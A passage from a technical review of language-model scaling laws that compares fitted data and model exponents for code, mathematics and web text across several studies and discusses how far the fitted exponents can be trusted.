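| FineWeb-Edu | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A power law in the loss therefore does not require power laws in the data. But the exponents still depended on the data, and α roughly halved between the simplest text and the real text. So the experiment counts against some explanations of why scaling laws exist, but not against the idea that each corpus has its own exponent.

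The random-walk result doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues' formula either. In a random walk, only the latest token is useful for predicting the next one, so a longer context doesn't help. The loss can fall only if the model makes better use of that token, and the exponent is then δ, which their theory doesn't predict from the text.

The training method also affected the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the same FineWeb-Edu text with a context of 100 tokens, larger batches, and a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates, α was 0.35 and β was 0.51. These shifts are larger than those between FineWeb-Edu and text generated by a two-layer transformer. Comparing domains is informative only if the training method stays the same, and even then the result may hold only for that method.

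### Compressibility

*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) made an earlier attempt to predict exponents from the text, using the file compressor gzip. Pandey generated artificial languages from six grammars, the simplest with 3 grammatical categories and 20 words and the most complex with 100 categories and 2,000 words. Pandey then measured how far gzip could shrink each dataset, trained models of six sizes on it, and fitted the standard scaling law.

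The paper reports fitted exponents for five levels of compressibility. Both exponents fell as the text became harder to compress, β from 1.31 to 0.14 and α from 1.05 to 0.56. By the formula for dividing a compute budget C, the best amount of data would grow as C^0.45 for the easiest text and C^0.80 for the hardest. Pandey concluded that hard-to-compress text needs relatively more data, while easily compressed text, such as code, needs relatively larger models.

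The fits are too poor to support precise conclusions. Four of the five reported loss floors are negative, one of them −1,693, and a cross-entropy loss can't be below zero. The paper may have printed the logarithms of the constants, since researchers often fit these laws in logarithmic form. The −1,693 would then mean a floor of practically zero, which is also impossible for a grammar with random choices. The training runs were also tiny, with at most 100 million tokens for models of 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest model saw no more than 0.07 tokens per parameter.

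The general pattern is more credible than the numbers. The exponents still changed with compressibility when Pandey kept the vocabulary the same and varied the rest of the grammar, and they stayed roughly the same across different grammars that compressed about equally well. But a very small grammar can be learned almost completely, which may explain the steepest curves. Pandey acknowledges that the study doesn't show the same effect in real datasets.

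### Predictions for code, mathematics and web text

Each of these theories gives a condition under which the exponent for code or mathematics would be larger or smaller than for web text, but none yet gives a number for it.

| Theory | Exponents are larger than for web text if | Tests on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold (Sharma and Kaplan) | The data has fewer dimensions | GPT-2 on web text, where only the lower bound held |
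| Skill frequencies (Michaud and colleagues) | Rare skills account for less of the text | One fit to The Pile, which mixes many domains |
| Entropy and correlations (Cagnetta and colleagues) | γ/(2ρ) is larger | WikiText, but no broad web corpus, code or mathematics |
| Compressibility (Pandey) | The text is easier to compress | None that compared fitted exponents |

Only Pandey's theory makes a clear prediction for code. Because code compresses better than prose, the theory implies a larger α and an even larger β, so a developer should spend relatively more of a growing budget on model size. The additive fits to StarCoder support the larger α but imply the opposite about model size. Barkeshli and colleagues' results could suggest a smaller α for code. They treat lower entropy as a rough sign of greater complexity, α fell as their texts became more complex, and code has lower entropy than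 web text. But entropy alone can't determine α. Their random graph, in which each point has about 13 neighbours, has an entropy of roughly 2.6 nats, which is lower than FineWeb-Edu's, yet its α was twice as large.

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula does not determine even whether β should be larger or smaller for code. A program may use a variable or function defined hundreds of lines earlier. If this makes correlations in code fade slowly, ρ is small and β should be larger. But distant definitions may also mean that a predictor needs a long context to remove its remaining uncertainty, which would make γ small and β smaller. Long mathematical proofs raise the same problem, because later steps depend on earlier definitions and results.

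Testing this would take fairly little compute. A researcher could count token pairs in a code corpus to get ρ, train a few modest models to get γ, and publish the predicted β before measuring how the loss falls with more data. But if the errors were as large as those for WikiText, the prediction would be too imprecise to distinguish domains whose exponents differ by 10% or 20%.

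## Code and mathematics measured against web text

None of the theories gives a scaling exponent for code or mathematics, so researchers have to measure it by training models on these texts. Several groups have done this for code. Most found exponents that differ from those of web text, but they disagree about whether code needs more training tokens per parameter.

### Hoffmann and colleagues' GitHub models

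*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* includes a small test of whether the scaling law depends on the corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on C4, a filtered scrape of the web, and on source code from GitHub, with the same tokenizer for both. For each corpus, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew with compute C as C^0.50 on C4 and as C^0.53 on GitHub.

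Hoffmann and colleagues called these results very similar to those for their main corpus. They concluded that the dataset makes no difference as long as training makes no more than one pass through it. Pandey instead takes the results to mean that developers should put slightly more of the compute budget for code into parameters. If the GitHub exponent is right, the best D/N changes as C^(0.47 − 0.53), or C^−0.06, so a hundred times more compute would lower it by about a quarter. However, each exponent is the slope of a line through only four points. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 give model sizes only about 15% apart, a gap that a small error in locating one of the minima could produce.

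These exponents describe how the best ratio of training tokens to parameters changes with compute, but they don't determine how high it is. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the ratio varies considerably between datasets even when parameters and tokens should grow in step. Its fit to the C4 runs gives α = β = 0.353 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at every compute budget.

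### A grid of 117 code models

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, training 117 models on public GitHub code by combining nine model sizes with 13 amounts of data. Their list of configurations covers models from 0.2 to 3.2 billion parameters (the abstract gives 3.8 billion as the maximum) and data from 2 to 128 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore ranges from below 1 to above 600. Kricheli and colleagues argue that a fit needs this kind of spread to separate the model term from the data term. Luo and colleagues measured the loss on a company's private codebase, which reduced the risk that the models had already seen the test files.

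The standard law fitted to these runs is

L = 0.2193 + 534/N^0.4853 + 76.1/D^0.2983

Halving the model term takes about 4 times as many parameters, while halving the data term takes about 10 times as much data. The data term is therefore harder to shrink, and more of each budget increase should go into data. By the formulas for the best N and D,

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)) = C^(0.187/0.784) ≈ C^0.24

Under the full formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters roughly triples with a hundred times more compute, from about 65 at 4.84 × 10^19 operations to about 200 at 5.36 × 10^21.

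Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible law called Farseer, in which the data exponent depends on model size. The fitted β falls from about 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.19 for the largest, so the single value of 0.2983 is a kind of average. Farseer fitted the 117 runs a little better, with a mean error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%. Its predicted optimum at 5.36 × 10^21 operations was 150 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues then trained three larger models at that budget, using ratios of 150, the familiar 20, and 424.

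| Tokens per parameter | N (billions) | D (billions) | Measured loss | Forecast, standard law | Forecast, Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 | 127 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 | 341 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 | 567 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had a loss 1.2% lower than the model trained on 20. Most of the loss is irreducible. If the fitted irreducible loss of 0.2193 is right, the reducible part was 8% lower, and a developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would need roughly 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss.

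The best ratio is less certain. The standard law predicted that 424 tokens per parameter would be almost as good as 150, but the measured loss at 424 was worse even than at 20. A parabola through the three measured losses against log(D/N) has its minimum near 80 tokens per parameter. One run at each ratio is not enough to determine the exact value, especially since the gap in loss between 20 and 150 is not much larger than Farseer's average error on the original grid. But the results suggest that the best ratio for this corpus is well above 20 and well below 424.

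Luo and colleagues attribute the high ratio to repetition in code. A model learns the common patterns quickly, then needs a great deal more text to encounter a new one. They suggest that better data, such as a larger share of complex programs, may help more than adding tokens.

Luo and colleagues didn't train models on prose alone, so their comparison depends on the earlier prose runs for which other researchers developed the Farseer law. They found that the best ratio is higher for code than for prose at every budget, and that the gap widens with compute. Liu and Gore also analysed the Farseer prose runs and found that the best N grows as the square root of C, which would keep the ratio for prose constant. The two analyses therefore disagree about the prose baseline as well as about whether exponents can differ from one third. For code, the fitted β is close to one third, but the fitted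 α is 0.49.

### Mixing prose into code

Good code is scarcer than prose, so Luo and colleagues tested whether prose could partly replace it. They repeated all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% prose, and again with 30% code and 70% prose. They counted only the code tokens in D, so at the same N and D, training on the first mixture used about 1.4 times as many total tokens as training on pure code, and training on the second used about 3.3 times as many.

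In the fitted curves, adding prose to the training data helps very small models. At 31.6 million parameters, both mixtures give a lower loss on code than pure code does below about 40 code tokens per parameter, and the mixture with 30% prose keeps its advantage up to nearly 300. At 173 million parameters the benefit has almost disappeared, and at 940 million pure code is better at every ratio.

The smallest model trained had 200 million parameters, so the clear benefits of prose come from extrapolating the fitted law to smaller sizes. The result at 940 million parameters is better supported because it lies within the range of the experiments. It is also more striking, since the models trained on mixtures did worse on code even though they were trained on the same amount of code plus extra prose. These results cover only loss on code, and a developer may still want prose so that the model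 can follow instructions or explain its work.

### Differences between programming languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Code*, treat code as several domains. They trained 60 models on each of seven programming languages, with up to 3.1 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens. Python had the largest α and β, while Rust, which has much stricter rules, had notably smaller ones. Python also had the highest loss floor, and C# had the lowest.

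This supports the view that exponents depend on the corpus, since the architecture was the same for every language. But it doesn't fit Pandey's version, in which more compressible text has larger exponents. Python's high floor suggests that it is harder to predict than the other languages, yet its loss fell fastest. If the languages differ this much, the exponent for "code" depends partly on which languages a corpus contains.

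Yang and colleagues conclude that code models gain more from extra data than from extra parameters. Their final fit, for a recommended mixture of languages with loss measured on writing and translating code, has β = 0.686 and α = 0.219. By the standard formula, these values instead favour adding parameters. With a large β, the data term shrinks quickly and the model term accounts for most of the remaining reducible loss, so the best ratio of data to parameters (D/N) would fall with compute as C^−0.52. The fit may not be reliable enough to act on, because β ranged from 0.08 to 1.20 in separate fits for individual translation directions, such as TypeScript to Rust.

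### Code tests and knowledge questions

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared the best model size for different tests. They used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Their standard training mixture was about 58% text rich in facts, 20% code and 22% other text. They measured task loss (the prediction error on the correct answers) on 19 datasets covering programming tasks and factual questions such as TriviaQA's. To guard against finding patterns by chance, they formed their hypotheses on half of the tests and checked them on the other half.

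Roberts and colleagues used Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 to set a reference, the best model size for general loss. The best model for every set of knowledge questions was larger than this reference and trained on less data, while the best model for every code test was smaller and trained on more. They left one code test, SWE-bench, out of their averages because the best model size for it at low compute budgets fell outside the range they had trained.

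Both kinds of test used the same models within each budget, so differences in training can't explain the gap between code and knowledge. If loss on knowledge questions always rose with loss on code tests, the same model would be best at both. The result is therefore evidence against using one test loss to choose a model size for every skill. It doesn't directly refute Brandfonbrener and colleagues' train-to-train law, which compares models trained on different corpora.

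The training mixture could still explain part of the gap, because it contained almost three times as much factual text as code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% at the smallest budget, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. The best model size for code tests increased with the share of code. The best size for knowledge questions also increased with the share of factual text, though less clearly. At equal shares of relevant text, knowledge questions still needed more parameters than code tests.

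A rough calculation shows why more code should have this effect. Suppose code makes up a share p of the tokens in the corpus, and only that code helps with code tests. The data term becomes B/(pD)^β, and the best N is proportional to p^(β/(α+β)). If α = β, the exponent is 1/2, so raising the share of code from 11% to 82% would make the best model about 2.7 times larger. Other text also helps with code, so the real effect should be smaller. Part of the apparent need for more data in a mixed corpus is therefore a need for more code.

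Roberts and colleagues suggest that factual questions need more parameters because facts are hard to compress and a model has to store them individually, while many programs follow a few shared patterns. They didn't test this explanation directly. Code tests covering many languages needed more parameters than Python tests did, which fits the idea that rarer languages are harder to compress, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

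The best N also depends on the validation text. For the standard mixture at the smallest budget, it differed by more than 30% between web pages and The Stack, a collection of source code. The gap was still above 10% at the three largest budgets. At fixed compute, a model with 30% more parameters sees fewer tokens, so its ratio of tokens to parameters (D/N) is about 40% lower.

### Data exponents across 52 open models

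Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for the effect of code in existing models. They collected 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose training mixtures are public, sorted the training text into eight domains, and fitted the models' scores on 11 benchmarks. More than half of the models solved no problems in HumanEval, one of the 11 and a set of short Python problems, so for HumanEval the fit used the bits per byte each model needed to predict the correct solution.

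The data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 for models trained on all of Dolma 1.7, a large mixed corpus, and 0.18 for models trained on Dolma without its code. At these exponents, halving the reducible term would take about 5 times as much data with code in the corpus and about 47 times as much without it.

These exponents are estimated from very few models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the Dolma models for *DataDecide*, which tests how well small experiments identify the best of 25 training corpora. Hamidieh and colleagues used 30 of these models, at five sizes from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, so each mixture has about five points. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so a curve fitted to D alone can't separate the model term from the data term.

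The drop from 0.45 to 0.18 therefore describes what happens when models and datasets grow together, and some of it may be due to α. Some may also be due to the floor, since a model that has seen little code probably has a higher floor on a Python test. Five points are too few to estimate both a floor and an exponent accurately. The amount of data varied by a factor of less than 7, so the figure of 47 is extrapolated far beyond the measured range. The models with code in their corpus had a lower loss at every size, and that comparison requires no fitted exponent.

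To use all 52 models together, Hamidieh and colleagues let each domain change the data exponent:

L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × Π (u_k D)^(−γ_k u_k)

Here u_k is the share of training tokens from domain k, Π is the product over all domains, and γ_k is domain k's coefficient for the benchmark. If the shares stay fixed while D grows, the data term falls with an exponent of β plus the sum of u_k γ_k over all domains. Text from domain k speeds up progress on the benchmark if γ_k is positive and slows it if γ_k is negative.

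| Training domain | γ for HumanEval | γ for GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Encyclopedia | −0.69 | +0.24 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 |

Moving 10% of the tokens from web text to code would raise the exponent for HumanEval by 0.1 × (0.47 + 0.45), or about 0.09. The coefficient for mathematics is larger, at 1.34, but this doesn't show that training on mathematics improves programming more than training on code does. Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of any model's training text, so it adds only a few hundredths to the exponent within the observed range. Before fitting, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced each score with a value based on its rank among the models, so the coefficients can't be compared directly with exponents fitted to ordinary loss.

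The data are observational, and the developers of these models changed many things at once. Hamidieh and colleagues found that α and β could trade off against each other, with the best β varying tenfold at almost the same quality of fit. They argue that the γ values are more reliable because the mixtures were only weakly correlated with model size. But two underlying directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the mixtures, which leaves little information for estimating eight coefficients per benchmark. The new law did predict models left out of the fit much better than the law without domains, explaining 92% of the variation on HumanEval compared with 41%. This shows that composition matters, but a change in coefficients or floors might have captured much of the same variation.

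They also trained new models on the mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst for a benchmark. For HumanEval, the predicted best was half mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was half books and 40% encyclopedia text. At 150 million parameters, the loss was 0.72 bits per byte with the predicted best mixture, 0.87 with an equal mixture of the domains, and 1.06 with the predicted worst. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst on all three benchmarks tested, at two model sizes. However, most developers would have guessed the order for HumanEval without a scaling law. Two model sizes are also too few to tell whether the exponents are right.

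### Mathematics

The evidence on mathematics in these studies is thin. Brandfonbrener and colleagues provide the most direct fit, for ProofPile 2, in which the optimal N grows as C^0.46 under the additive law. The optimal D/N would then rise slowly, as about C^0.08, which is close to their result for code. But ProofPile 2 combines scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of mathematics.

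Henighan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone in 2020, but they used program-generated problems. Hamidieh and colleagues' coefficients come from corpora with hardly any mathematics, but in their follow-up runs, a 150-million-parameter model trained on half mathematics and 40% encyclopedia text had a 15% lower loss on GSM8K than one trained on an equal mixture. This is decent evidence that mathematical text helps with mathematical problems. None of these studies measured a data exponent on a corpus of purely human-written mathematics, so a developer has little basis for choosing a different D/N for such a corpus.

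### Why the studies disagree about data per parameter

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The GitHub exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues describes how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as compute grows, while Roberts and colleagues compared ratios at the same compute. Code could need more tokens per parameter than web text at every current compute budget even if its ratio were slowly falling.

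The table gives both quantities where the published fits allow it. The ratios are calculated at 4.84 × 10^19 operations, the largest budget in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' main set.

| Fit | Training text | Best D/N | Change with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues, additive law | Web text (FineWeb) | 14 | Nearly constant |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues, additive law | Code (StarCoder) | 23 | C^0.1 |
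| Luo and colleagues, standard law | Code (GitHub) | 65 | C^0.24 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Code (GitHub) | Not given | C^−0.06 |
| Yang and colleagues, final fit | Seven programming languages | Not given | C^−0.52 |

The choice of formula also matters, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues' combined formula fits their runs about as well as the additive law and gives code and web text the same best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found their minima without assuming a formula for how loss depends on N and D, but they had few compute budgets. Yang and colleagues measured loss on writing and translating programs, which may improve differently from loss on ordinary code.

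Researchers also count parameters and tokens differently. Luo and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network processes, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. Leaving them out makes N smaller and D/N larger, especially for small models. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) puts the best ratio for English at about 60 bytes of text per parameter, which is 20 tokens per parameter if a token averages three bytes, but only 15 if it averages four. These differences could explain some of the gap between 23 and 65, but probably not all of it.

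Differences in the texts are another cause. Luo and colleagues trained on public repositories and tested on private production code, so more data may have helped partly by covering programming styles missing from the earlier data. Their corpus also had a particular mix of programming languages, which matters if Python and Rust have different exponents. The baseline for web text also varies, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found a best ratio of only 10 to 12.

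Only two of these studies, by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, trained separate models on code and on web text under the same conditions. Both found small differences between the code and web exponents, but in opposite directions. There is stronger evidence that code needs more data per parameter at a given compute budget, from Luo and colleagues' larger runs, Roberts and colleagues' code tests and the additive fits to StarCoder. A developer training mainly on code therefore has good reason to try ratios well above 20 tokens per parameter, but little reason to trust the published exponents for a budget a hundred times larger.

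## How far fitted exponents can be trusted

Researchers estimate an exponent by training models, recording the losses and fitting all five constants of the scaling law at once. Quite different sets of constants can fit the same losses, and details of the training can change the losses themselves. Some of the reported differences between code and web text may therefore come mostly from the fitting or the training rather than the text.

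### Different exponents from the same losses

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher trains models on 1 to 16 billion tokens, with models so large that the model term is negligible. Two laws fit the results:

First law: L = 2.00 + 2,390/D^0.40

Second law: L = 1.88 + 357/D^0.30

| Training tokens | Loss, first law | Loss, second law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.600 | 2.592 |
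| 4 billion | 2.345 | 2.350 |
| 16 billion | 2.198 | 2.190 |
| 16 trillion | 2.013 | 1.919 |

Within the range of the experiment, the two laws' predicted losses differ by less than 0.01, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. With a thousand times more data, they differ by 0.09. The second law predicts a loss of 2.013 at about 270 billion tokens, while the first predicts the same loss at 16 trillion. The second law predicts the lower loss despite its smaller exponent because its floor is lower.

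The coefficient B and the exponent β trade off because B is the size of the data term at D = 1, a training set of a single token, which no experiment comes near. The runs determine B/D^β only at the token counts used in training, so a fit with a larger β needs a larger B to pass through the same losses. At around 4 billion tokens, raising β by 0.1 multiplies B by about nine if the floor stays the same.

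The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted the standard formula to more than 400 training runs and used their findings to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Quantity | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
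|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

In the refit, B rose fivefold, but β and the loss floor also rose, and at 10 billion tokens the floor and the data term still add up to about 2.275 in both fits. The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters changed much more. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

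Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs when they should have summed them, which made their optimizer stop too early and their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would require about 600,000 runs.

The new standard errors allow a rough comparison of domains. If each exponent has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between two corpora's exponents has a standard error of about 0.03. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' β values of 0.42 for web text and 0.44 for code would be indistinguishable, while their α values of 0.43 and 0.55 would probably differ. The errors in that study may be larger, since it had only 88 runs per corpus.

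A better optimizer doesn't remove all of the ambiguity in the fitted constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

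Some of this range comes from poor optimization, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold. These figures are extremes, so a typical error would be smaller. They are also large partly because loss falls very slowly at that scale, so a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute.

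The constants with the smallest fitting error may still forecast poorly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit its error rate almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best forecast beyond a billion examples.

### Twenty-three versions of web text

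*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether data change the exponents. The researchers made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering or deduplicating it and nine by having a language model rewrite some or all of the text. They trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, and never repeated data within a run. This report uses α for parameters and β for data, as the paper's results do, but the paper's background section reverses the two.

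Across 12 filtered datasets, α ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 and β from 0.18 to 0.25. Cleaner text did not consistently have larger exponents. Removing pages with offensive content raised α from 0.35 to 0.43, but then removing badly formatted pages lowered it to 0.41, and removing exact duplicates lowered it to 0.35. Rewriting text also changed both exponents. α was 0.38 for original web text and 0.47 for the same kind of text rewritten as questions and answers, while β was 0.32 for the original and 0.29 for the rewritten text.

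Word frequencies, which Hutter's theory uses to predict β, do not easily explain these shifts. Across the filtered datasets, the exponent of the token-frequency distribution was almost uncorrelated with β and had a weak negative correlation with α (−0.37).

The coefficients moved closely with the exponents. The rank correlation between A and α was 0.88 for the filtered datasets and 0.93 for the synthetic ones, and between B and β it was 0.96 and 0.97. Ardalani and colleagues describe this as a tension: a change that improves the exponent tends to worsen the coefficient. But the correlation is weak evidence of a real trade-off in the data, because the arithmetic of the formula would produce much of it anyway. If all the datasets give similar losses at the tested sizes, any difference in β, whether real or due to noise, forces B to move in the same direction.

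The fitted constants also depended on the validation text. Ardalani and colleagues tested the models on a dozen or more kinds of text, including Wikipedia, books and legal documents, and checked whether each constant ranked the training datasets in the same order on all of them. The average rank correlation was only 0.46 for α and 0.32 for β on the filtered datasets, compared with 0.76 and 0.91 on the synthetic ones. Rewriting seems to have a fairly consistent effect on the exponents, while the effect of a filter depends heavily on the validation text.

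They also checked the stability of their fits on 299 pairs of training and validation sets. In 59% of the pairs, the fitted floor fell below 0.1, which is implausible for human text. This happened in 82% of pairs with fewer than 30 runs and 26% of those with more than 45. It also happened in almost every pair where the models had to predict code or academic papers, which are rare in their training data. The comparison of domains is therefore least reliable where the training and validation domains differ most.

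To stabilize the fits, they added a penalty that pulls the floor towards a value calculated from token frequencies. Near-zero floors then occurred in only 3.3% of pairs, and the datasets still had visibly different exponents. This is decent evidence that the differences aren't just noise. It is weaker evidence of their size, because the calculated value is well below 1 nat per token, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the floor for web text at 2.15. A floor that is too low makes the exponents too small, which may be why these β values are about half of those Brandfonbrener and colleagues found.

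The paper's most striking results depend on extrapolation. At the compute budget of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the fits imply that the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 182 between filtered datasets, and that removing exact duplicates reduces the compute needed by 99%. But the constants printed with the curves don't describe plausible models. For the dataset without offensive or badly formatted pages, they imply a loss of about 8 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues' law for FineWeb gives 2.5. A different tokenizer couldn't explain such a gap. The printed constants may be averages over several validation sets, and such averages don't necessarily produce a realistic curve. The fits are reasonable evidence that data cleaning affects more than the coefficients, but they aren't reliable enough for choosing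 a model size.

### Training details that change the exponent

Ardalani and colleagues trained every model with the same peak learning rate and a batch size of one million tokens, so a run on 100 million tokens updated the model only about 100 times. Earlier work shows that choices like these can change a scaling law considerably.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated why the best model size grew so much faster with compute in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results than in Hoffmann and colleagues'. They reproduced the 2020 result on two web corpora, then corrected the method step by step. The table gives the exponent of compute (C) in the formula for the best model size (N) after each step.

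| Training and analysis | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the learning-rate warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The corrections changed the exponent by about 0.34, while the exponents for the two corpora never differed by more than 0.03. Both corpora are web text, so the result doesn't show that code would behave the same way. But in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' additive fits, the exponents for web text and code differ by only 0.05, and a modest flaw in the training method could produce a difference of that size.

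Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a reliable scaling law requires. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters on educational web pages, with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). They fitted the law to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger ones. With 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

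Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore raises the losses of small models more than those of large ones, which makes the curve look steeper and the exponent larger.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same batch size and peak learning rate for every corpus, which could have created a false difference in exponents between domains. If those settings suited web text better than code, they would have raised the loss most for the small code models and made code's α appear larger. No study has shown that this explains their result, but the identical settings don't rule it out.

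Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes less accurate as it is extrapolated further beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues derive how errors grow when the loss floor is known and the law is fitted as a straight line on log-log axes. With four model sizes, each double the last, a 1% error in the largest model's reducible loss becomes an error of about 3.7% in the prediction for a model ten doublings larger. In practice the floor is unknown, and their estimates of it varied widely between independent samples of 128 runs per size.

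They recommend small experiments for comparing architectures while the data stay fixed. They expect research on data to need different techniques, because models trained on different data may have the same loss but different abilities. An accurate exponent for each domain wouldn't solve this problem.

### Requirements for a sound comparison

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they often omit details needed to replicate them and differ in formula, training, evaluation and fitting. A convincing comparison of domains would have to control for all these differences.

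Researchers should tune hyperparameters separately for each domain and model size, with equal effort in each case. They also need runs with widely different ratios of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* gives a method for screening a planned set of runs before training, using their ratios and one exponent.

Researchers should evaluate all the models on the same validation sets, including text from every domain in the comparison, and report losses in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. With a single tokenizer, converting to bits per byte multiplies all the losses on a given text by the same number, so it changes A, B and E but not the exponents. The conversion still matters for comparing coefficients across texts.

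Each study should report an uncertainty interval for the difference between domains and the range of forecasts from other constants that fit almost as well. Another method is to find the best model size at each compute budget by fitting a parabola to the losses. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this method and examines how it behaves when α and β differ, as they may for code.

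The most persuasive test of fitted exponents is to forecast the losses of larger models that were not used in the fit. Testing α and β separately in this way would require at least two large models per domain, one with many tokens per parameter and one with few. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had only one large model per domain.

### The distance to frontier models

Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table compares this run with the largest run in each study.

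| Study | Largest run (operations) | Llama 3.1 405B used |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.2 million times more |
| Porian and colleagues | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1.5 million times more |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 10^21 | 38,000 times more |
| Ardalani and colleagues | At most 4 × 10^21 | At least 9,000 times more |
| Luo and colleagues (code) | 5.4 × 10^21 | 7,000 times more |
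| Hoffmann and colleagues (Chinchilla) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 65 times more |

If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, 10,000 times more compute means 100 times more data. An error of 0.02 in β then changes the predicted data term by about 10%. The loss forecast may still be usable, because most of the loss at that scale is the floor. But the error is as large as the difference in β between web text (0.42) and code (0.44). The comparisons of training domains in the table all stop below 10^22 operations, so whether a difference that small persists at frontier scale remains untested.

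## Repeating data in different domains

Most of the fits compared so far come from models trained on each token once. Developers run out of fresh text first in code, mathematics and other specialised domains. Luo and colleagues tried three ratios for large code models, and 150 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss. If that ratio held at larger sizes, a 30-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 trillion tokens of code. For comparison, Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected 15 trillion tokens of English web text for *InfoLaw* (2026) and had 3.7 trillion left after removing duplicates. When a domain is too small for the compute available, a developer can repeat it, have a model rewrite it, or fill the gap with other text.

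When a developer repeats a whole corpus, the model sees every token the same number of times. A developer may also repeat only part of the corpus, either by accident, when cleaning misses duplicates, or on purpose, by making many passes over a small mathematics collection while training mostly on web text.

### Effective data

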